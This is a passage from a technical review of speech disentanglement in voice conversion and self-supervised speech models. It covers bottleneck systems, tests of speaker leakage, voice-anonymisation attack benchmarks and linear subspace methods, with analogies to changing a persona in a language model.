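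One proposed explanation for pitch conflicts in voice conversion is that the speaker embedding holds too little information about a person's habitual prosody. The embedding comes from a small sample of speech, but learning someone's prosody would take hours of recordings. The decoder can't rebuild the pitch from the embedding, so training pushes the missing pitch information through the content bottleneck. This is harmless during reconstruction, when the content code and the embedding describe the same person, but during conversion they describe different people and conflict.

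They solved this by giving the decoder the pitch separately. They took the logarithm of the pitch in each frame and adjusted it for the speaker's average and spread, which kept the shape of the intonation but removed the range of the voice. The decoder learned to restore the range from the speaker embedding. If a man whose pitch averages 120 Hz rises to 150 Hz, a woman who averages 200 Hz and has the same spread should rise to 250 Hz.

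To check that the content code no longer carried pitch, the researchers froze the content encoder and trained a new decoder that received no pitch. The converted speech stayed within the target speaker's range, but its intonation was random. This suggests that the content code no longer contained the source's pitch and that the embedding held only part of the target's prosody. When they gave the full system a constant pitch, it produced monotone speech. Listeners preferred the new system to AutoVC in 93.4% of comparisons for male-to-female conversion, but in only 51.8% for female-to-female, where AutoVC's pitch jumps were smaller.

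This gives the converted voice the target's average pitch, but the voice still follows the source speaker's intonation. If the source speaker ends every sentence on a rising pitch, the converted voice will too.

Zhao and colleagues found the same link between prosody and speaker in features taken from speech recognisers. They trained one recogniser to label every frame and another only to get the sequence of sounds right. The first recogniser's features kept more of the source's pitch and loudness, and listeners found the converted speech more natural but less like the target speaker. These features also kept more of the source speaker's voice. A classifier trained on recordings of 633 people identified the speaker from them 68.9% of the time, compared with 32.2% for the second recogniser's features.

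*Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced SpeechSplit, a more ambitious system with separate codes for rhythm, pitch and content. The researchers had speaker labels but no rhythm labels. A pitch-tracking program can extract the pitch, but its output also contains rhythm, because it shows how long each voiced sound lasts. To work around this, they gave three encoders different inputs.

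- The rhythm encoder receives the intact spectrogram, but its code is extremely narrow.
- The content encoder receives a spectrogram with damaged timing. The researchers cut it into pieces of about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and randomly stretched or squeezed each one, to between half and one and a half times its length.
- The pitch encoder receives the pitch, adjusted for the speaker's range and with its timing damaged in the same way.

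Only the rhythm encoder receives the true timing, so its code has to carry the rhythm, and that code is too narrow to carry much else. The words must then come from the content encoder and the pitch from the pitch encoder, while the speaker label supplies the voice.

A theorem shows that the best possible reconstruction separates the factors perfectly, but only under strict assumptions. It assumes that content, rhythm, pitch and speaker are all independent, that each code has exactly enough capacity for its own factor, and that the stretching damages only rhythm. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may not hold in practice.

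In tests with 20 speakers, SpeechSplit could change rhythm, pitch or voice one at a time, and listeners mostly heard only the intended change. When the rhythm code was too wide, changing the "rhythm" changed everything, and changing pitch or voice did nothing. As the bottleneck argument predicts, what each code represents depends on its width.

Listeners rated the sound quality of the original recordings 4.65 out of 5, compared with 3.79 for conversions of pitch alone, 3.21 for rhythm alone, and 2.79 for all three factors together.

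The rhythm code also contained more than rhythm. The researchers replaced it with the loudness of the speech over time, which marks the syllables but doesn't identify the words. The syllables came out at the right times but with the wrong sounds. SpeechSplit's rhythm code must therefore have contained some information about which sounds belonged at which times. A system can change one factor cleanly in its output even though the code for that factor contains traces of another, and in this case the system seems to have depended on those traces.

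### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly combine these methods rather than replace them. *TVTSYN* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes or disguises a voice during a live call. The system still learns its content code by predicting cluster labels from HuBERT. It then compresses 512 numbers per frame to 8 and replaces those with the nearest of 4,096 stored values, which allows 12 bits for every 20 milliseconds of speech.

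Quamer and colleagues compared four versions of the content code: the original 512 numbers, a set of scores computed from them, the 8-number bottleneck, and the quantised bottleneck. They averaged each code over a recording and plotted the results with t-SNE, which draws each list of numbers as a point and tries to keep similar lists close together. Each speaker's recordings formed a tight cluster with the original code, a looser one with the scores, and a still looser one with both bottlenecks. But native and non-native speakers of English remained apart in all four plots. The researchers explain that a foreign accent is partly content because it changes the sounds and stress of speech.

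These plots are only weak evidence about leakage, because t-SNE distorts distances and the comparison includes no classifier. When the researchers removed the bottleneck, a program's prediction of listeners' ratings for sound quality fell from 3.91 to about 3.4, but the converted speech was hardly any closer to the source speaker. Quantisation seems to have loosened the speaker clusters in the code but done little to hide the source speaker in the output. Perhaps the decoder already relied on the target speaker's embedding and made little use of the traces of the source speaker.

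TVTSyn also changes how the decoder receives the speaker embedding. AutoVC supplies the same embedding at every frame, although a voice's character varies from sound to sound. TVTSyn expands the embedding into 48 components, and the content code determines how they are mixed at each frame. Removing these components lowered the quality score to 3.45 and left similarity to the source unchanged. Speaker and content start as separate codes, but the decoder has to combine them closely for the speech to sound natural.

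TVTSyn predicts pitch and loudness instead of copying them from the source. This helps hide the speaker and also removes much of the emotion. An emotion recogniser had an average recall of 37% on TVTSyn's output, compared with 57% on the output of a 2024 system from the same laboratory. Quamer and colleagues wanted this result because emotion can help identify a speaker, but it would be a serious fault in a system for dubbing films.

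They also tested two systems from 2025. DarkStream sorts its content codes into clusters, much as van Niekerk and colleagues did. It hid speakers better than TVTSyn but had twice the word error rate, 10.8% against 5.35%. GenVC turns speech into a series of tokens and has a language model continue a sample of the target voice. Its output resembled the target speaker less than any other system's did, and its small version had a word error rate of 8.2%. Current systems, at least those fast enough for live use, therefore still face a trade-off between hiding the speaker and keeping the words.

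### When the split succeeded

All the successful systems had outside information about at least one factor, nearly always the speaker. Yuan and colleagues cite Locatello and colleagues' impossibility result as their reason for using speaker labels. The information also has to cover the speakers being converted. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, AutoVC's conversions matched the target voice 89.9% of the time for speakers in the training data, but 60.0% for new speakers, for whom the system had only a short voice sample. The match rate for their own system fell less, from 92.2% to 81.1%.

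The bottleneck's width also had to suit the data. When van Niekerk and colleagues ran AutoVC on audiobook recordings, a speech recogniser got 73.3% of the converted words wrong, and listeners rated the speech's naturalness 1.09 out of 5. AutoVC's designers had reported scores above 3 on studio recordings. The difference may have several causes, but a bottleneck that suits one dataset may not suit another. Setting the width was also the hardest part of getting SpeechSplit to work. The researchers adjusted it by blanking out one code at a time and checking that only the matching factor disappeared from the output. Chan, Qian and colleagues (2022) found this tuning slow and fragile, so in *SpeechSplit2.0* they replaced it with signal processing that removes unwanted information from the recording before it reaches each encoder.

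Ordinary language models meet neither of these conditions. Their activations are wide, and their later layers don't receive a separate persona code that would make persona information in the activations redundant. If persona and capability do lie along separate directions, that separation comes from the training data, not from a constraint like AutoVC's bottleneck.

Finally, the factors had to vary independently. Speaker and sentence nearly do, and splitting them worked best. Accent does not, because it belongs to the speaker but also changes the sounds of the words. It weakened along with speaker information in ContentVec, probably survived in the soft units, and remained visible in every version of TVTSyn's content code. Narrowing the bottleneck would not settle whether accent should count as speaker or content, so someone has to decide whether a Spanish speaker's English should keep its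 accent in the new voice, then choose the labels and alterations to match.

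## How was leakage between speech factors measured?

Researchers usually test for leakage first by training a classifier to identify the speaker from the content codes, as Qian and colleagues did with AutoVC. But a weak classifier may do no better than guessing even when the codes contain speaker information. Speech researchers have therefore developed several other tests, and a system that passes one can fail another badly.

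### Identifying the speaker from the content code

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2023), in *ACE-VC*, used a classifier to test a voice conversion system that has no narrow bottleneck. They took a network pretrained on unlabelled speech and trained it to recognise both words and speakers, with a separate code for each task. At first, speaker information leaked into the content code. To reduce the leak, they shifted the pitch of each recording and added a disentangling loss, equal to 1 minus the cosine similarity between the content codes of the original and shifted versions.

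They then trained classifiers on recordings of 40 people and tested them on five new recordings of each person.

| Code | Speaker-classifier accuracy | Characters the speech recogniser got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker code | 97.5% | not applicable |
| Content code, trained without the loss | 62.5% | 2.9% |
| Content code, trained with the loss | 37.5% | 2.9% |

The loss made the speaker much harder to identify and did not affect the recognition of words. Hussain and colleagues describe this as effective removal of speaker information, but the classifier still identified the speaker 37.5% of the time, 15 times the 2.5% expected from guessing. An accuracy figure means little without its chance level, since 37.5% would be worse than guessing if there were only two speakers.

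Accuracy also sets a lower limit on the amount of leakage. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, if a classifier choosing among 40 equally likely speakers is wrong a fraction e of the time, the code must hold at least this many bits about the speaker:

log₂ 40 − h(e) − e · log₂ 39, where h(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

With the loss, e is 0.625, so the minimum is 5.32 − 0.95 − 3.30, or about 1.1 bits, compared with 2.4 bits without the loss.

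These measurements are minimums, because a better classifier might find more leakage. Suppose a content code has two numbers, and one speaker's recordings have the codes (1, 1) and (−1, −1) while another's have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear classifier, which separates the speakers with a straight line, can get at most three of the four right. Subtracting one speaker's average code from the other's doesn't give a direction either, because both averages are (0, 0). But the product of the two numbers is always 1 for the first speaker and −1 for the second, so a classifier that can multiply them can get all four right. Hussain and colleagues used small three-layer networks, which can learn some patterns of this kind, but a larger network with more recordings might have identified more speakers.

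A classifier can also overstate leakage. The recordings came from audiobooks, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the book or the microphone as well as the voice. A content code should contain the book's vocabulary, so identifying a speaker from that vocabulary isn't evidence of leakage. Having everyone read the same sentences would rule out vocabulary as an explanation.

### Converting the voice and testing the output

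The decoder may not use any speaker information in the content code, so a swap test checks the converted speech, using a speech recogniser for the words and a speaker-verification system for the voice.

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original. If "close the window" comes out as "close a window", the rate is one in three, or 33%.

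The equal error rate (EER) is harder to interpret. A verifier accepts two recordings as the same speaker if their similarity score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and the EER is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. An EER of 20% means that the verifier rejects 20 of every 100 same-speaker pairs and accepts 20 of every 100 different-speaker pairs. An EER of 50% means that it does no better than chance.

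Whether a high EER is good depends on which recordings the verifier compares.

| Question for the verifier | Meaning of an EER near 0% | Meaning of an EER near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Did this source speaker produce the converted speech? | The source speaker is exposed | The source speaker is hidden from this verifier |
| Does the converted speech match the target better than it matches other people? | The conversion closely matches the target | The conversion is no closer to the target than to anyone else |
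| Is this a real recording of the target or a conversion? | Conversions are easy to detect | Conversions pass as the target |

Hussain and colleagues asked the second question, so a low EER was good. Their system's EER was 5.5% for speakers in its training data and 8.4% for new speakers, compared with about 4% for real recordings. AutoVC's was 24.3% and 36.3%. In *DeID-VC*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the first question about AutoVC, so a high EER was good. Its EER was 41.8% for source speakers in the training data and 36.1% for new ones. AutoVC did worse with new speakers in both studies, which meant a higher EER in Hussain's and a lower one in *DeID-VC*.

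A high EER can also come from bad audio. A system that produced only noise would hide every speaker, so the EER should be read alongside a word error rate. In the DeID-VC tests, a speech recogniser got 42.5% of AutoVC's words wrong even for familiar source speakers, so damage to the sound may have helped to hide them.

The average can also hide differences between people. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall EER of 27% for one system, with 34% for women and 20% for men. An acceptable average could also include a few people whom the verifier recognises nearly every time.

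Similarity rank disclosure ranks the possible speakers by their similarity to a recording and calculates how many bits of information about identity the true speaker's rank reveals. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) applied it to speaker embeddings, pitch and speech sounds, and found leaks that the EER had missed.

### When the rhythm code carries words

Researchers can swap any factor, not just the speaker. In *Adversarially Learning Disentangled Speech Representations for Robust Multi-factor Voice Conversion*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained their own copy of SpeechSplit, which has separate codes for rhythm, pitch and content. They combined the content, pitch and voice of one recording with the rhythm of a recording of a different sentence. The output should have been the first sentence with the timing of the second, but it contained words from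 the second sentence.

The speech recogniser's word error rate was 43.9%. Like AutoVC's leftover pitch information, the leaked words did no harm in training because all the codes came from the same recording. Only swapping in a code from another recording could reveal the leak.

Wang and colleagues then restricted the rhythm code to zeros and ones, so it could carry less information about words, and the error rate fell to 28.9%. But they tested only 20 pairs of recordings and gave no error rate for unconverted speech, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors came from leakage. The word error rate counts a donor's word and a badly synthesised word in the same way. If "close the window" becomes "close the garden", the rate is 33% whether or not "garden" was in the donor's sentence. Comparing the output with both sentences would help distinguish these cases.

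Dai, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Information Sieve*, studied a similar problem in a speech synthesis system that takes its words from typed text and its style from a reference recording. The style code was large enough to hold some of the reference's words, and the synthesised speech had missing, blurred and inserted words, with a word error rate of 29.4%.

Following AutoVC, they kept only every 32nd step of the style code and repeated it to fill the gap. This lowered the error rate to 11.3%, and listeners' naturalness ratings rose from 3.54 to 3.82 out of 5. The error rates came from 50 sentences with a single neutral style, so they don't show how much a more expressive reference would leak.

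### How much of the source speaker remains

Voice conversion researchers often check only whether the output resembles the target. Wellington, Liu and Yamagishi (2025), in *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion*, also measured its resemblance to the source. They converted one person's speech to another's voice, computed a speaker embedding for every recording, and collected three sets of cosine similarities:

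- A: source and target
- B: converted speech and source
- C: converted speech and target

If nothing leaks, the converted speech should be no more similar to the source than the target is, so B should be close to A. If a lot leaks, the converted speech may be as similar to the source as it is to the target, in which case B will be close to C.

To compare the sets, the researchers used the earth mover's distance. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. If two distributions have the same shape but one is 0.1 higher, the distance between them is 0.1. The researchers define leakage as:

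L = distance between A and C / distance between B and C

L is 1 when B matches A, and it grows as B approaches C. The target was a man with a southern English accent. The researchers chose source speakers who differed from him in one respect at a time, using one collection of everyday recordings and another of studio recordings.

| Source speaker | L, everyday recordings | L, studio recordings |
|---|---|---|
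| Matched to the target | 1.10 | 0.57 |
| Female | 6.53 | 1.17 |
| Scottish accent | 3.03 | 1.12 |
| Midlands accent | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Aged 50–56 | 2.72 | not tested |
| Recorded in a car, not an office | 2.08 | not tested |

Gender leaked most in the everyday recordings, while L stayed near or below 1 in the studio recordings. Differences in the recording environment also raised L, so some of the apparent speaker leakage may come from the room or car where the speech was recorded. A system with codes for content, pitch and speaker has no separate code for background noise, so the noise can pass through with the content.

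The findings about particular traits are tentative. For each comparison, the researchers converted speech between two people, each chosen for having the most typical embedding in their group. Some groups were tiny, and only two speakers in the everyday recordings had a Northern Irish accent. A poor conversion that resembles neither person can also bring B and C together, and the researchers note that converting between genders tends to distort the sound. They measured similarity with the same speaker encoder that the conversion system used, which they intended as a worst case, but a different encoder might detect other traces.

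### Attackers who adapt

A verifier trained on ordinary speech may fail on converted speech simply because it sounds unfamiliar. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2020, tests for this. Teams build systems that anonymise recordings by disguising the speaker while keeping the words. Other researchers then play the attacker, who has some recordings of each suspect and tries to work out who is speaking. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) set out several attack models, with attackers who differ in what they know and do:

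- An ignorant attacker is unaware of the anonymisation and compares the disguised recording with the suspects' ordinary recordings.
- A lazy-informed attacker has a copy of the anonymisation system and also disguises the suspects' recordings, but still uses a verifier trained on ordinary speech.
- A semi-informed attacker disguises a large training set too, and retrains the verifier on it.

In the 2024 competition, the semi-informed attacker retrained the verifier on 104,014 disguised recordings of 921 people, which helps because the verifier can learn which differences between speakers survive the disguise. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several live systems under the 2024 rules, with and without retraining. A high equal error rate (EER) means the speaker is well hidden, and undisguised speech scored 5.2%.

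| System | EER, verifier trained on ordinary speech | EER, verifier retrained on disguised speech |
|---|---|---|
| TVTSyn | 47.6% | 14.6% |
| Stream-Voice-Anon | 47.2% | 15.9% |
| DarkStream | 47.3% | 21.8% |
| LiveAnon | 48.8% | 32.3% |

All four systems seem to hide the speaker almost completely without retraining, with little difference between them. With retraining, TVTSyn's equal error rate (EER) falls by 33 points, to less than half of LiveAnon's.

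Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify 40 speakers from the content codes of two of the systems. It was right 28.8% of the time for LiveAnon and 32.5% for Stream-Voice-Anon. This small difference would not have predicted the gap between their retrained EERs, which were 32.3% and 15.9% respectively. The classifier used only the average and spread of each code over a recording, so it may have missed speaker information in the timing. The systems also have different decoders, which may use the information in their codes differently.

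Retraining doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), 11 teams attacked seven anonymisation systems from the 2024 competition. The standard semi-informed attacker had already been retrained on each system's output, but the best teams still lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points. For six of the seven systems, the winning team adapted a large existing speaker-recognition network to the anonymised speech. The organisers concluded that the 2024 results had overestimated privacy, though they still put the best systems' EERs above 25%. The later report on the 2024 competition gives the leading systems' EERs under these attacks as at least 20% in one passage and below 20% in another. It also says that the systems' ranking changed.

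The 2026 competition uses a stronger attacker from the start. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) describes a verifier trained on about 9,000 hours of converted speech and then adapted to each system's output. The four English baseline systems had EERs of 4.7%, 14.3%, 16.9% and 21.3%, compared with 3.9% for undisguised speech. The highest-scoring of them had reached 34% in 2024. Not all of this fall is due to the attacker, because the 2026 test also compares men's voices with women's, which may be easier to tell apart.

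LiveAnon's score fell in the same way. Its EER under the 2026 rules was 26.1% before the attacker adapted to its output and 18.0% afterwards. It had scored 48.8% under the 2024 rules and without retraining.

Two of the multilingual baselines transcribe the speech and read the transcript aloud in a new voice. The first also uses the original pitch, loudness and timing in altered form, while the second predicts them from the text. Averaged over four languages, the EER was 11.8% for the first and 40.5% for the second, so most of the speaker information that remained in the first system's output seems to have been in the prosody.

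The second system scored about 46% or more in French, Spanish and German, but only 22.7% in English. Its synthesiser receives little besides the transcript, so the words may have helped to identify the English speakers, who were reading from audiobooks. One team in the earlier attacker competition had trained its system on text alone. The attacker had also learned from converted English speech, which may have made it stronger in English.

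### Checking that the speech is still useful

A system can hide the speaker and keep the words but still destroy other information in the speech. The system with the highest EER in 2024, at 49.5%, transcribed each recording and read the transcript in a synthetic voice. A speech recogniser got only 3.75% of the words in the synthetic speech wrong, compared with 1.85% in the original recordings, so the separation was nearly perfect by these two measures.

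But the competition also asked teams to preserve emotion, which might matter to a call centre analysing customers' calls. An emotion recogniser's average recall across anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech was 71% on the original recordings and 30.6% on this system's output, compared with 25% for guessing. The recogniser almost never identified sadness.

This result also depends on the recogniser used. The emotion recogniser was trained only on ordinary speech, so it may have missed emotion that one retrained on synthetic speech could detect. The organisers trained the word recogniser on ordinary speech to estimate how usable the output would be for real listeners and existing software. An attacker has good reason to retrain a recogniser on synthetic speech, even though a customer may be unable to.

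### Why a plot is not a leakage test

Two-dimensional plots, like the ones Quamer and colleagues drew of TVTSyn's codes, can also miss leakage. Separate clusters suggest that a code contains speaker information, but the code may still contain it when the clusters overlap.

Suppose a code has 512 numbers. One is close to 0 for the first speaker and close to 1 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. The other 511 depend only on the words and have a variance of 1. Differences in the words then contribute about 1,022 to the squared distance between two recordings, and a change of speaker adds about 1. A plot that keeps nearby points together will arrange the recordings almost entirely by their words, so the two speakers will overlap. But a classifier that checks whether the speaker-dependent number is above 0.5 will almost never misidentify the speaker, because 0.5 is five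 standard deviations from either speaker's average.

### Four tests for a claimed separation

The same tests can be used on a language model whose persona researchers have tried to change or remove:

1. Retrained reader: train new probes on the altered activations, including nonlinear ones, and report the chance level. A probe trained before the change is like the lazy-informed attacker. It may stop working when an edit removes one direction or collapses a whole subspace, even if the persona is still readable elsewhere.
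2. Swap: combine the persona from one example with the task from another, then check the output for both. If a careless schoolboy's persona comes from a reply about fractions, fractions should not turn up in an answer about history.
3. People or roles not seen in training: repeat the test with new ones. A method that works for the schoolboy and the accountant may fail for a nurse.
4. Downstream use: give the model work that depends on what was supposed to stay the same, such as solving arithmetic problems or writing code. Include skills that the researchers did not set out to protect, since those are the ones that the other tests are most likely to miss.

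## Why can a linear map change a voice and keep the words?

Ordinary language models have no built-in split like AutoVC's. Their closest parallel in speech is the self-supervised model, which learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting parts of them. One example is HuBERT, the source of several of the content codes described above. Its training uses no speaker labels and doesn't reward separating voice from words. Even so, researchers can multiply such a model's activations by a single matrix and hear the same words in another person's voice.

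WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, like HuBERT, learn to fill in hidden stretches of speech from the sound on either side. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) learns to pick out the true next frames from a set that includes decoys. Each model produces one activation, usually 512 to 1,024 numbers long, for every 10 or 20 milliseconds of speech. At this scale, content means the phone, an individual speech sound such as the "f" in "fin".

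### Speaker directions and phone directions

Liu, Tang and Goldwater looked for speaker and phone directions in two CPC models and a similar model called APC (*Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, 2023). Using audiobook recordings of 40 people, they averaged the activations of all the frames from each speaker and, separately, of all the frames of each of 39 phones. A speaker's average contains little information about any particular sound, because everyone uses much the same mix of phones.

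They then ran principal component analysis (PCA) on each set of averages. PCA finds the direction along which the averages vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The directions from the speaker averages define a speaker subspace, and those from the phone averages define a phone subspace.

In the larger CPC model, CPC-big, the absolute cosine between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its closest phone direction averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26. The two subspaces are therefore nearly orthogonal, but so are most pairs of directions in a 512-dimensional space. If the 39 phone directions were random, the closest one would still have an absolute cosine of about 0.1, so an average of 0.13 is not enough to show that training separated speaker and phone information.

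The separation was also incomplete. Liu and colleagues ran PCA on the averages for every combination of speaker and phone. Of the 13 main directions, ten matched only phone directions and one matched only a speaker direction. The other two matched both kinds, distinguishing men's voices from women's but also containing some information about phones.

### Collapsing the speaker subspace

If speaker and phone directions are orthogonal, researchers should be able to delete one set without affecting the other. To collapse a direction v of length 1, they subtract each activation's projection on it:

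z′ = z − (z · v)v

In the earlier example, the activation (3, 2) had a projection of 1.2 on the carelessness direction (0.8, −0.6). Collapsing that direction changes the activation to (2.04, 2.72) and reduces the projection to 0. The projection on the orthogonal arithmetic direction (0.6, 0.8) stays at 3.4, but the projection on the overlapping arithmetic direction (0, 1) rises from 2 to 2.72.

Liu and colleagues collapsed all 40 speaker directions and trained new linear probes on the result. They then repeated the test, collapsing the top 57 directions of a speaker subspace computed from 251 other people. The table gives the error rates for CPC-big.

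| Test | Original activations | Collapsed, subspace from the same 40 speakers | Collapsed, subspace from 251 other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the speaker | 0.45% | 82.3% | 65.5% |
| Identifying the phone | 25.2% | 25.4% | not reported |
| Matching sounds across speakers | 4.1% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The last test compares, for example, one person's "aba" and "apa" with another person's "aba", and checks whether the activations for the second person's "aba" are closer to those for the first person's "aba" than to those for "apa". This test became slightly easier after the collapse, presumably because differences between voices no longer interfered.

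The probe still identified the speaker 17.7% of the time (an error of 82.3%), although Liu and colleagues describe the speaker information as nearly all gone. Guessing among 40 speakers would be right 2.5% of the time, so the probe was right about seven times as often as guessing. For speakers who played no part in finding the subspace, it was right 34.5% of the time, nearly 14 times the rate for guessing. By Fano's inequality, each frame still held at least 0.3 bits about the speaker in the first case and 0.9 bits in the second. The probe used only one 10-millisecond frame at a time, and a classifier that combined the hundreds of frames in a recording could do much better.

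Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, investigated this failure on new speakers. They used five methods to compute speaker subspaces in HuBERT from 40 people, and tested each subspace on 40 others. For phones, the best methods found subspaces that captured nearly all the phone information and left little of it outside. No method did this for speakers. When the researchers computed the speaker subspace from the test speakers, the results were almost ideal, so the original subspaces had probably overfitted to their 40 speakers.

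Using 1,172 speakers helped only a little when the subspace had 40 dimensions. Larger subspaces, of up to 700 dimensions, captured more speaker information but also more phone information. Phones remained readable even when as many as 500 dimensions were removed, which suggests the activations store them redundantly. Even so, Naowarat and colleagues conclude that linear methods can't remove all the speaker information without harming phone recognition.

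They also tested BERT, a language model, on short biographies labelled by gender and profession. Two methods found different subspaces that were each enough to read gender, so deleting one could leave the other. Removing gender took only a single direction and didn't make professions harder to read. But removing the subspace for 28 professions with LEACE, a method designed for erasure, did make gender harder to read. Removing a single direction can show no side effects simply because it is too small to overlap with much else.

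Other linear methods also leave some speaker information behind. In *Eta-WavLM*, Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025) predicted WavLM's activations from a speaker embedding and subtracted the prediction. A classifier's accuracy among ten speakers fell from 82.3% to 55.7%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though the speakers' clusters had disappeared from a two-dimensional plot. Nonlinear probes may detect still more. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reports that such probes found information about speakers, especially their age, that linear probes had missed.

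### Does training create the right angles?

Networks with random weights are a better baseline than random directions, because they process real speech. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares six trained models with two untrained ones. It introduces a measure called cumulative residual variance (CRV), which gives more weight to overlap along the directions that matter most.

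To calculate CRV, they collapse the speaker directions one at a time, largest first, and record how much of the variance among the phone averages remains. They then plot this against the share of speaker variance removed so far. CRV is the area under the curve, and a value of 1 means the subspaces are orthogonal.

Suppose the first speaker direction accounts for 80% of the speaker variance and the second for 20%. If collapsing the first leaves 90% of the phone variance and collapsing both leaves 50%, CRV is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If collapsing the first leaves 60% and collapsing both leaves 50%, CRV is 0.58. Both cases lose half the phone variance, but in the second case most of the overlap lies along the first speaker direction.

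All six trained models had high CRV. In the untrained CPC model, the two largest speaker directions lined up closely with the two largest phone directions, so training must have separated them. But an untrained HuBERT also had fairly high CRV in its last layers, though lower than the trained models', so the network's design may account for some of the separation.

Layers with higher CRV also tended to be better for identifying phones, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across the trained models. How evenly the phone averages spread across different directions predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.94 when Mohamed and colleagues included the untrained models. Orthogonality to the speaker may therefore be partly a by-product of a well-organised phone space.

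### LinearVC

Collapsing only deletes the speaker. In *LinearVC*, Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of replacing one speaker with another. They took a few minutes of speech from each person and matched every source frame with the target frame whose WavLM activations were most similar. This matching depends on content affecting the activations more than voice does, because otherwise an "ee" from one person might match an "s" from another.

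With the source frames as the rows of a matrix X and the matched target frames as the rows of Y, they found the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖²

This is ordinary linear regression, with one solution for all 1,024 numbers in an activation. To convert a new recording, LinearVC multiplies each frame by W and passes the result to a vocoder. On test recordings, a speech recogniser got 4.9% of the words wrong after conversion, compared with 4.3% in the originals. LinearVC matched two state-of-the-art systems in listeners' ratings of naturalness and similarity to the target.

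Kamper and colleagues then restricted the map to find out which kinds of change it had to make. The EER in the next table measures how well conversions pass as real recordings of the target speaker, so higher is better.

| Permitted change | WER | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Add one vector | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Rotate or reflect | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Rotate or reflect, and add a vector | 5.0% | 28.3% |
| Any linear map | 5.4% | 31.8% |

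For comparison, the recogniser got 4.1% of the words wrong in the original recordings. Every version kept the words. When one vector was added, the researchers heard the voice change considerably, but it sounded like someone other than the target.

A likely reason is that the difference between two people's voices varies from sound to sound. Suppose one speaker's "ee" is at (5, 0) and "s" at (0, 5), while another speaker's are at (4, 3) and (−3, 4). The best single vector to add is the average difference, (−2, 1), which moves the first speaker's sounds to (3, 1) and (−2, 6). The two sounds stay well apart, so the words stay the same, but each sound is still about 2.2 units from its target. A rotation of about 37 degrees moves both sounds exactly onto their targets.

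This complicates the findings of Liu and colleagues, who represent each speaker by an average. An average can't show how a person's "ee" differs from their "s". If the averages contained everything about a voice, swapping one for another would complete the conversion. Persona steering also usually adds a single vector, so it could likewise move a model away from its old character without producing the intended one. *SSL-GMMVC* (2026) takes the dependence on sound further by fitting a mixture of linear maps, each for a different region of the activation space.

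### How many dimensions do the words need?

Kamper and colleagues also built a version that separates the factors explicitly. After matching frames across several speakers, they looked for one content matrix C that all of them share and a separate matrix S for each speaker k:

Xₖ ≈ C Sₖ

Each row of C describes one frame with r numbers, where r is the rank. The matrix Sₖ turns these numbers into the activation that speaker k would produce. Undoing the source speaker's matrix and applying the target speaker's converts the voice. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, finds the best C and Sₖ for any chosen rank.

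At a rank of only 16, the recogniser got fewer than 4% of characters wrong, and the words were clearest at rank 24. But the voices were poor at such low ranks because the speaker matrices were also too small to capture the target. Similarity to the target improved as the rank rose, then worsened above 200, probably because the source speaker had begun to leak into C, as happens when AutoVC's bottleneck is too wide. The researchers chose a rank of 100, which gave a WER of 4.7% and an EER of 35.2%.

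They conclude that speaker and content occupy distinct subspaces. But their equation multiplies content by a speaker matrix, whereas two separate subspaces would suggest adding a speaker part to a content part. The experiment shows more directly that different speakers' sounds are arranged in nearly the same way, and that a linear map can convert one speaker's arrangement into another's.

*Universal Speech Content Factorization* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to speakers outside the original set, using ten seconds of the target's speech. The word error rate was 2.7%, compared with 2.2% when both speakers were in the original set, but similarity to the target fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Similarity did not fall when only the source speaker was new, so the drop comes from estimating a new target's matrix.

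They also tested for leakage by comparing speakers on the same phone, so that a verifier couldn't use differences in content. The EER rose from 21.8% for WavLM's activations to 36.4% for the content code, which means the code held less speaker information. The EER was still 35.3% when the code had as many dimensions as WavLM, so having fewer dimensions explains little of the improvement.

*Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) found that the speaker matrix encodes a speaker's average pitch, while the content code encodes how the pitch moves during a sentence. Changing one speaker dimension moved the average pitch between 100 and 250 Hz, but large changes also made the speaker sound like a different gender. Changing one content dimension moved pitch over a similar range without this side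 effect, even though that dimension had predicted pitch only weakly. Changing it too much made the vocoder fail, and a change meant to lower the pitch raised it.

### Why would prediction produce this geometry?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models separate speakers from phones because the two vary independently in speech. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea mathematically for networks that predict the next token. To predict well, such a network must track the probability of each hidden state of the world.

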